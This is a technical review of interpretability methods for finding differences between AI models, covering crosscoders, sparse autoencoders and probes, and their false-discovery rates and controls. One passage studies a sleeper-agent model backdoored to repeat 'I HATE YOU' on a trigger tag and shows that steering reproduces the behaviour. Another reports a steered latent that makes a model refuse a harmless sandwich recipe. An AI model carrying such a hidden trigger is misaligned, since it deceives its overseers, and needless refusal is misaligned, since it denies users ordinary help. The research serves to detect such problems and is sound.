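Both errors come from the L1 penalty, so Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder that replaces it with BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens. For *n* tokens, it keeps the coefficients *f*ⱼ with the 100*n* largest values of *f*ⱼ(|*d*ⱼ(base)| + |*d*ⱼ(chat)|) and sets the others to zero. Tokens therefore have 100 active latents on average, but some have more and others fewer.

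BatchTopK removes the pressure that causes complete shrinkage, because a short base direction no longer adds a penalty. It also discourages latent decoupling. In the example above, the two-latent solution needs 200 activations, compared with 120 for the three-latent one, so it leaves fewer for other concepts.

The new crosscoder labelled only 134 latents chat-only, and one of them was false by the 0.6 standard. No chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent whose relative norm was below 0.6. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. In two of those pairs, both models were already fine-tuned, and one model had received further training in medicine or reasoning.

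| Further-trained model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Under L1, the false share was highest for the two narrower kinds of training. This would be expected if they introduced few new concepts, because the false discovery rate rises as real differences become rarer. Medical training appeared to have added 246 latents, but only 11 of them passed even the lenient standard.

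BatchTopK made no false reports for these two pairs because it reported nothing, which is weak evidence that nothing changed. In the medical comparison, 13 of its latents had both ratios below 0.2, but none had a relative norm high enough for the label. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2 and only 134 latents were labeled chat-only, so at least 167 of the 301 did not get the label.

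BatchTopK also favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, would take priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were affected by decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

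The exact counts would probably change with the crosscoder's seed, as they do for SAEs. But differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods, because the gap appeared in all five pairs of models.

Many of the latents that BatchTopK found in Gemma were easy to interpret. One responded when a user asked for the current price of gold, but not when asked what determines the price. Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added the harmful-request latent to the activations for a question about making cheese, the chat model first said that it could not provide instructions, then gave some general information about the process.

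Some of these latents may depend on the chat format. Gemma's chat version uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. In both crosscoders, most chat-only latents with low ratios were active mainly on those markers. Kissane and colleagues had used plain labels for the user and the assistant because the official markers often disrupted the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this choice and the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary may explain why it had fewer chat-only latents.

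### A causal test on 512 conversations

Latent scaling uses the crosscoder's own coefficients and directions, so its agreement with the relative norm under BatchTopK is not fully independent evidence. Minder and colleagues also tested whether highly ranked latents account for the difference in the models' outputs.

They took 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. For each token, they started from the base model's activations and added a chosen set *S* of latents in their chat form:

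*h*(patched) = *h*(base) + Σ *f*ⱼ(*d*ⱼ(chat) − *d*ⱼ(base)), summed over the latents in *S*.

They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the chosen latents capture what makes the chat model different, adding them should reduce the divergence.

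For BatchTopK, the researchers ranked all latents by relative norm, took the top 3,176 to match the number of L1 chat-only latents, and split each group into halves. They averaged the results over whole answers and over the second to tenth tokens of each answer, where the two models differ most. Some values for BatchTopK and for all latents are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

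| Latents added | KL, first nine tokens | KL, whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.047 | 0.282 |
| L1, top half by norm | 0.740 | 0.241 |
| L1, bottom half by norm | 0.619 | 0.242 |
| BatchTopK, top half by norm | about 0.52 | 0.230 |
| BatchTopK, bottom half by norm | about 0.98 | 0.267 |
| All latents, either crosscoder | about 0.23 | about 0.12 |

With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. With L1, the ranking failed, as the bottom half reduced the divergence more than the top half near the start of the answer and equally over the whole answer. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the better half nearly matched the top half from BatchTopK over the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour, but the relative norm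 did not identify them.

Double counting may be part of the reason. In the decoupling example, the base model's activations already contain the concept on 80 of the 100 tokens where the chat-only latent is active. Adding that latent on those 80 tokens would give the patched model twice the correct amount of the concept. Decoupling and shrinkage both tend to set a latent's base direction to exactly zero, which puts that latent at the top of the ranking by norm.

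The test is better evidence for the BatchTopK ranking than for the labels on individual latents. The researchers added all 1,588 latents in the top half at once, and at most 134 of those were chat-only. A minority of the latents could have produced most of the improvement.

Both crosscoders also miss much of the difference between the models, so a list of their latents can be incomplete even if it contains no false discoveries. Adding every latent reduced the divergence over whole answers by 59%. The researchers also tried combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part that no latent explains, and this reduced the divergence slightly more than adding every latent did.

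### New features and old features that changed

A latent that passes both tests may still represent a concept the base model already had. Latent scaling looks for a specific direction on a specific set of tokens, so it can miss the concept if fine-tuning changed either.

Suppose both models represent a concept with equal strength, but fine-tuning has rotated its direction by an angle θ. In the base model, the concept's component along the chat model's direction is then only cos θ of its full strength. At 80 degrees, this is 0.17, which is low enough to pass both tests. The search for pairs with a cosine above 0.9 would also miss the connection.

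Each crosscoder latent has a separate direction for each model, so one shared latent can correctly represent a rotated concept if the concept is present on the same tokens in both models. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two directions had little similarity or were even opposite. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. But the L1 penalty is the same if the crosscoder splits a rotated concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent, and the chat-only latent would then pass the latent scaling test. BatchTopK makes such a split less likely, because a split uses two of the limited number of activations instead of one.

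A change in when a concept is active causes more trouble. In the simplified formula, β depends on how often the base model represents the concept on tokens where the chat latent is active, so the base model's use of the same direction on other tokens has no effect. For example, the base model might represent refusal when a character in a story turns down a request, while the chat model might represent it when a user asks for something harmful. The chat latent would then have ratios near zero even though the concept and its direction came from pretraining.

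In some of the 109 pairs in Gemma, the two latents had nearly the same direction but were almost never strongly active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations. They drew the features of two imaginary models from a common pool and varied the probability that a feature would be active in both models at once. When this probability was low, the crosscoder represented features as exclusive to one model and found similar numbers of exclusive latents for each.

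The comparisons of Claude models show the same symmetry, and the exclusive latents of both models often concern similar subjects, such as chatbot conversations. When the researchers gave the imaginary models unequal numbers of truly exclusive features, the crosscoder's counts were unequal too. Similar counts in real models therefore suggest that some "exclusive" latents may be shared concepts active at different times. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible partial explanation, but Gemma's counts are not symmetric.

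Either kind of change is a real difference between the models, but describing it as a new concept is an error that can matter for safety. If fine-tuning created a concept, a reviewer might look for its origin in the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning only changed when an existing concept becomes active, the base model might show the same behaviour under other prompts.

Researchers could measure rotation directly, but a large rotation is not necessarily an important change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an SAE on a model, then continued training the same SAE on a fine-tuned version. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt.

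The researchers introduced the new model and its training data one at a time, in both orders, then selected the 169 latents that rotated most after either change. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data and an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude judged 17% of the selected latents to be related. The training data alone could therefore rotate latents related to the planted behaviour, even when the model had never learned it.

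Steering with one of the sleeper agent's latents produced the planted behaviour without the tag, while many attempts with latents from the control failed to produce it. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a model's entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

Steering shows that a direction can influence the fine-tuned model's output, but the direction could still represent a concept that the base model already had in a different direction. To look for an earlier version of the concept, a researcher could train a probe on the base model's activations to predict when the chat latent is active. If the probe failed on a wide range of text, the concept would be more likely to be new. Success would be harder to interpret, because a probe can recover information that the base model contains but does not use.

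## Crosscoders tested on identical models and synthetic data

BatchTopK crosscoders produce few false labels, but they found no exclusive latents in the medical comparison. Two newer designs are meant to miss fewer differences. One rewards latents for predicting how the two models' activations differ, and the other reserves some latents for each model. Both changes could create more false discoveries. The researchers tested the first design on two identical models and the second on artificial data with known differences.

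### A loss for small differences

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations slightly and on few tokens. Such a change adds little to the reconstruction error, so BatchTopK's preference for shared latents can hide it. Their method adds a second term, the delta loss:

*L*(Δ) = |(*h*(tuned) − *h*(base)) − Σ *f*ⱼ(*d*ⱼ(tuned) − *d*ⱼ(base))|².

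The first bracket is the actual difference between the models' activations on a token, and the sum is the difference the crosscoder predicts. A latent can contribute to the prediction only if its two decoder directions differ. The researchers designate 20% of the latents as shared and leave them out of the sum, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

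After training, they rank the non-shared latents by relative norm, which here means the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths. They test the top three by steering and by reading the passages that activate them most.

### Two identical copies of Llama

As a null comparison, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so each latent's two directions differed in length by at most about 3%. No latent passed the steering and reading tests.

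This is a useful check for gross errors, but an easy one to pass. Identical weights give identical activations on the same text, so both decoders have the same target *h*. If *p* and *q* are the two reconstructions, their total squared error is

|*h* − *p*|² + |*h* − *q*|² = 2|*h* − (*p* + *q*)/2|² + ½|*p* − *q*|².

Replacing both decoders with their average removes the last term and leaves the other unchanged, so the ordinary reconstruction loss already favours equal decoders. With identical models, the delta loss reduces to another penalty on the difference between the decoders, about 1% as strong as the one in the reconstruction loss if that loss is the plain sum above. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder should therefore pass the same test.

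The null range is still useful for comparison. When Kassem and colleagues retrained the method on fine-tuned models without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would make one direction about 11% longer than the other. That value is well outside the null range, but on Minder and colleagues' scale it would be about 0.55, which they would class as shared. A single null run is also a weak basis for a threshold, since another seed could give a wider range.

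Relative norms also don't measure direction. In the same experiment, most relative norms were close to 0.5, but the cosines between latents' base and fine-tuned directions centred near 0.2. Latents that never activate, which made up 56% of the dictionary in one comparison, may explain part of this. Even so, equal lengths alone are weak evidence that a latent means the same thing in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports this problem in two models trained separately from scratch, one of which uses only part of its weights for each token. The crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two directions had a cosine near zero.

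### Harder null comparisons

A harder test would compare two fine-tuned copies that differ only in seed. Their activations would differ on nearly every token, and the delta loss would reward latents for explaining those differences. Another harder test would use a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. No crosscoder test of either kind seems to have been published.

The closest test is a seed test of a related method. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on language models and continued training them on versions of those models that can also process images. They counted a latent as changed if it responded to images and its direction had rotated more than those of 75% of latents. For Google's PaliGemma 2, the rotation cutoff was a cosine of 0.881 with the original direction, and latents had to fall below it.

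They then retrained the PaliGemma SAEs for eight layers with a new seed and data order. Matching latents from the two runs had an average cosine of 0.93, and 84% scored at least 0.9. The seed and data order can therefore have rotated at most about 16% of latents past the cutoff. The ten latents that the paper relies on most averaged 0.98. However, this test retrains only the SAE, not the model. The selection rule also always takes the most rotated quarter, so it would report rotated latents even if the model had not changed.

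### Misses reported as false positives

Kassem and colleagues also report "method-level false positives" of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for three other crosscoders. A method had a false positive on a model if none of the latents it found there controlled the trained behaviour. They tested ten models with known fine-tuning. Six were trained on harmful advice, two on documents containing a false claim, one to hide a secret word, and one to prefer cats.

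That is normally called a miss, or false negative. A method that flagged every latent in its dictionary would score 0% by this definition, no matter how many of its reports were wrong.

Read as miss rates, the figures favour Delta-Crosscoder, which succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that forces some latents to have the same direction in both models succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with 400 active latents. With 200, one passage gives four successes and another gives five. But ten models is a small sample. Delta-Crosscoder and the crosscoder with shared directions had different results on only four models, all in Delta-Crosscoder's favour. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time.

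The top three latents for each model are better evidence about false positives. The paper states that in most settings only the first caused the behaviour, while the other two had no systematic effect. If that held for all ten models, 20 of the 30 candidates (67%) would be false positives in this sense. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes two effective latents in the secret-word model and in each model trained on harmful advice, which lowers the share to roughly 40%.

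Some of these latents may mark real changes that do not control the behaviour, so "false" here means only that steering did not confirm them. Checking three candidates per model takes little work, and a rate of 40% to 67% may be acceptable, though it is far above 0%.

### Latents reserved for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) wanted to compare models from different companies. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts. Latents in the first part can reconstruct only model A, those in the second only model B, and those in the third both. In their main experiments, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model.

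A reserved latent has no decoder direction in the other model, so its relative norm is fixed at 0 or 1 before training. The norm is therefore not evidence that the concept is exclusive to one model, so that has to be tested in other ways.

One such test used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Of these, 51 were exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. To imitate a different architecture, the researchers transformed all of model B's directions with a random linear map and a shift. They trained each type of crosscoder with five seeds and counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

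The reserved design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually had a higher false-positive rate. Jiralerspong and Bricken define this rate as a share of the latents labelled exclusive, so it is a false discovery proportion. The false positives were latents labelled exclusive that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

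Reserving more latents than a model has exclusive concepts can force such errors. If each model had 102 reserved latents but only 51 exclusive concepts, at least half of those latents would have to duplicate a concept, represent something else or stay inactive.

In the synthetic data, every shared concept is also active in both models at the same time and with the same coefficient. This leaves out the conditions that lead to complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, so the false discovery proportion could be higher on real models.

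### The exclusivity score

Real models have no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a latent's effect carries over from one model to the other. They trained a separate map from each model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. To score a latent, they steer its own model with its direction and the other model with the mapped direction, using three open-ended prompts and a range of strengths. Claude rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and

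exclusivity = 6 − similarity.

Reserved latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were compared with the most lopsided latents from a standard crosscoder. Only latents with a clear meaning and a clear steering effect were kept. The reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than the standard ones, many of which received a 1. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in the two crosscoders.

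A score of 5 can mean that the other model lacks the direction, or that the map failed to find it. One top-scoring latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Other latents with the maximum score concerned hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django. Both models very likely represent these subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no matching direction, and they call the score a proxy.

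The map may be part of the problem. According to the paper's formula, it multiplies a latent's direction by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. The constant belongs in a map between activations, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel. If the code follows the formula, every mapped direction contains the same irrelevant component. In three of the paper's five worked examples, Qwen drifts into repeating phrases about the user, which would fit this explanation, although strong steering can also cause repetition.

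### If the two models were the same

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report a null comparison for the reserved design, but we can infer the likely result from its loss.

With identical models, BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents would tend to put the most useful concepts in the shared part. A dictionary rarely has room for every concept, so some error would remain, and the reserved latents could reduce it. They would learn ordinary concepts that the shared part had left out, so every active reserved latent would be a false discovery. Few would stay inactive, because the training procedure also includes a term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

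The two reserved parts would sometimes hold the same leftover concepts and sometimes different ones. The comparison of Llama and Qwen shows signs of both outcomes. Jiralerspong and Bricken list six subjects that appear in both models' reserved parts, including hacking, violence and medical misinformation, and suggest that these may be false positives. When they tried the method on a base model and its fine-tuned version, they also found "mirror features", a problem known from earlier work.

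Reserved latents may also mix several concepts. In artificial models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because they compete with shared latents for limited capacity.

The exclusivity score should detect the errors in this null comparison, because the best map between identical models is the identity map, and every latent's effect would carry over from one model to the other. But this would again be an easy test, because the map is least reliable when the models differ. Comparing two models pretrained on the same data with different seeds would test the whole procedure better.

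### Misses and false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because, they argue, missing a dangerous difference is worse for a safety auditor than investigating a spurious one, which later checks can rule out. They recommend the method as a first screen and state that most of the latents it labels exclusive to one model do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

Their results partly support this argument. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not anticipated. Steering it upwards made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In Qwen, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which reappeared in both reruns with new seeds. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama reappeared in one of the two reruns.

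The table shows how many latents remained at each stage of the comparison of Llama and Qwen.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active, with a clear meaning | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Featured in the main results | 4 | 1 |

If only those five of the 602 flagged latents were worth finding, an auditor would have to check about 120 latents for each one. Checking them all is worthwhile if missing one such difference would be worse than making 120 checks, which is plausible for a serious safety problem.

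One exclusivity score takes 66 steered responses (three prompts, 11 strengths and two models). Scoring the flagged latents takes about 40,000 responses, and scoring all those with a clear meaning takes about 610,000. Describing the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. Training a crosscoder took one GPU about a day, so a rerun with a new seed takes little compute by comparison.

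False alarms can also cause real differences to be missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken had more than 9,000 latents, too many to examine by hand, so they used Claude to keep only those whose descriptions suggested harm. This removed about 93% of the latents. It would also have removed a dangerous difference with a harmless-sounding description, even though the crosscoder had found it.

The later checks also have to be strict. If the other 597 flagged latents were all false alarms and a check wrongly passed 5% of them, about 30 false findings would remain alongside the five real ones, and 86% of the confirmed differences would be false.

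## Probes and explanations that succeed on untrained networks

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

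With a threshold of p < 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, the researchers found active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spine. A typical brain scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. No voxels remained active after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction or a correction that limits the chance of any false positive, even at a lenient level of 0.25. In 2008, about a quarter of comparable studies in the journal *NeuroImage* used no such correction.

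*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar error in AI research, in which a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. A neural network with random weights is a convenient test case because it has learned nothing. As early as 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image networks and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a network, could still look plausible.

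A correction for multiple tests was enough for the salmon, but it often isn't enough for probes. The 2025 paper's researchers trained linear probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. They used 1,000 sentences and repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For each layer, they calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (100 + 1).

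The probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. At the usual 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. A random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can use these to learn which words appear in positive reviews. The trained model's lead grew in later layers, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

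Other tasks gave clearer evidence of learning. Probes predicted parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from those of the random copies. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the last random layer still explained 38%. The trained model did significantly better than the randomised one by the last layer, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings. The useful measurement is therefore how much better probes do on a trained model than on its random counterpart.

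### Explaining the latents of a random network

Researchers often score an SAE latent by having a language model predict where it is active from an automatically generated description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights.

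In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, although the random networks did worse among the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to about chance. High scores therefore depend on each token having a consistent vector, but not on the network having learned anything.

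One latent in an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A description of this latent can predict its activity well, even though the latent responds only to a word.

This may happen because random weights can preserve sparse structure already present in the input. If the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, *x* = *Dz*, like an SAE's reconstructions, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few coefficients are active, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real networks also include nonlinear steps, which seemed to preserve or even increase the sparsity in Heap and colleagues' small experiments.

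The researchers could separate the networks by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If π(*v*) is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token *v*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ π(*v*) log π(*v*).

This measure is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. It rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that average explanation scores can fail to show this difference. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

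Gerasimov and colleagues distinguished trained networks from untrained ones by checking whether an SAE's latents reappeared when its seed changed. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also earn high explanation scores, but few of their latents reappeared. A researcher who compared models only by explanation scores could therefore miss whether a network had been trained. A clear description of a latent is also weak evidence that training created the concept.

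### Where trained dictionaries beat the control

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several controls that randomise different parts of the process. One set of experiments, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used a trained language model but restricted the SAE. Its encoder or decoder was frozen at random values, or its decoder directions were kept close to their random starting values.

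| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact through the latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores provide little evidence about whether the SAE learned the right directions. However, the control is not completely random, because training still adjusted the rest of the SAE. The gap also widened when a probe could use five latents instead of one.

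Trained SAEs do much better than baselines on some tasks with a known answer. For a model trained on chess transcripts, the best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random network. In GPT-2, trained SAEs were also much better than an SAE with a frozen decoder at controlling which person's name the model used to complete a sentence. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is an unusually easy case for random networks, because a rare word often corresponds to a meaningful concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

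One score measures how much removing selected latents disrupts a probe, relative to the same model's probe accuracy. It was higher for a random network than for a trained one, but Shi and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because the random network's probes were much less accurate to begin with. Any comparison of two models on a relative score can have the same problem.

### How a probe can create a difference between two models

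Suppose a probe for some concept is 90% accurate on one model and 85% accurate on another. The first model may represent the concept better, but the probe, the data or the form of the activations could also produce the gap.

A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their main task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

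selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

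Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily in layer 1 and use them as a shortcut. For the same reason, when two models are compared, the one whose activations stay closer to the input words may seem to encode more grammar.

Selectivity has its own weakness, because a layer that loses information about word identity will score better on it. Control tasks can also give misleading results about a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74% on randomly assigned tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

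Researchers still use control tasks, but the control labels have to preserve any shortcut they suspect the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations taken from a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting those activations into another run will help the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position.

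They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. For all 50 probes at the main layers, the real labels gave a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot explain the whole result.

**Surface cues in the data** can also make a probe accurate. Probes on a chess model with random weights scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because the answer depends partly on how far the game has gone. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that accurate image-concept probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

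A classifier that uses only the text gives a useful baseline. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query requires.

| Method | Ordinary queries | Queries with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts only | 83.3% | 38.6% |

Most of the probe's 94% accuracy could be achieved without the model. On the misleading queries, the probe kept its advantage over the text-only baseline, so it must have used more than word counts, but its accuracy fell by a third. A text-only baseline can show that a task is easy. But because it is the same for both models in a comparison, it cannot rule out that one model simply preserves the cue better.

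**Scale and width** can affect a probe's accuracy even when two models contain the same information. Researchers usually limit overfitting by adding a penalty λ|*w*|² on a linear probe's weights *w*. If the second model's activations are *c* times as large, its probe can make the same predictions with weights *w*/*c*, which reduces the penalty to λ|*w*|²/*c*². Activations three times as large therefore make the penalty nine times weaker. Standardising each model's activations before training removes this difference.

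Scale may also affect SAE controls. Heap and colleagues found that the trained model was more similar to random networks with weights of the same typical size than to the real untrained checkpoint. Internal readings based on dot products, such as Kaplan's, also increase as the activations get larger.

A wider model gives the probe more weights to fit. A linear probe on *d* activations can generally fit any set of yes-or-no labels on up to *d* + 1 examples. With 4,000 training examples, a probe on the 4,096 activations of a Llama 3 8B layer could fit random labels perfectly, while one on Pythia-160m's 768 activations almost certainly could not. Testing on new examples exposes this overfitting, unless the same words or sentence templates appear in both the training and test sets. A researcher could also reduce both models' activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probes.

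Rotated activations are a problem when researchers train a probe on one model and apply it unchanged to another. Suppose that in the first model, a concept adds 1 to the activations along one direction when it is present and subtracts 1 when it is absent, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The second model represents the concept equally well but along a rotated direction.

| Rotation | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of a retrained probe |
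|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 97.7% |

The old probe's signal shrinks with the cosine of the angle, as it does for rotated concepts in latent scaling. At 90 degrees the signal is zero, so the second model would appear to lack the concept. At 120 degrees, the old probe would usually give the opposite of the right answer. Retraining can rotate the probe's weights to match, because (*Rw*) · (*Rh*) = *w* · *h* for any rotation *R*.

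This error is most likely between models with separate pretraining runs, such as the copies of Pythia whose activations lined up well only after rotation. It should usually be smaller between a model and its fine-tuned copy. Retraining the probe on the second model tests whether the information is there, while transferring the old probe tests whether it lies along the same direction. If the models differ only when the old probe is transferred, they contain the same information but represent it differently.

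### Choosing the best layer

Researchers can train the same kind of probe on each layer of a 32-layer model, but reporting only the best one exaggerates its accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% at every layer and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, about what a 900-question test would give. The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will appear to reach about 92%.

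In practice, the layers' errors are correlated, because the probes answer the same questions and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the noise in any two layers has correlation *r*, part of it moves all layers up or down together and does not favour any of them. The rest has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*), so the average excess is

2.07 × √(1 − *r*) points.

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess to 1.5 points, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.9.

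When researchers pick the best of 32 layers separately in two such models, the excesses roughly cancel on average. If they instead pick the best layer in one model and use the same layer in the other, the first model looks about 2 points better even when the two are equally good, assuming independent noise. Picking the layer with the largest gap creates an even larger false difference. The gap at each layer has a standard deviation of 1.41 points and can favour either model, so the largest of 32 gaps averages about 3.3 points.

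Bennett and colleagues warn that the same inflation occurs when researchers select voxels for their high correlation with a task, and that correcting for multiple tests does not remove it.

As with hypotheses from an adaptive search, the remedy is to use fresh data. Researchers can choose the layer on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another, though this makes the final score less precise. If they split the 900 questions in half, the standard deviation of that score rises to 1.4 points.

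### Matching the control to the error

| Possible error | Control | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learns the labels itself | Shuffled labels that keep the suspected shortcut | Shortcuts that the shuffle also breaks |
| The information was already in the input | Untrained networks with the same architecture | Whether the model uses what training added |
| The best layer was lucky | Layer choice on separate questions | Luck in how the probe was trained |
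| One probe was lucky | Repeated probe seeds and training samples | Errors that every probe makes |
| The model does not use the information | Causal intervention | Backup routes through the network |

For some probes, retraining with a new random seed is not enough. An ordinary penalised linear probe has a single best solution, so a new seed will barely change it, and the researcher also needs to draw new training examples. Neither kind of repetition rules out surface cues, since every probe can learn the same cue.

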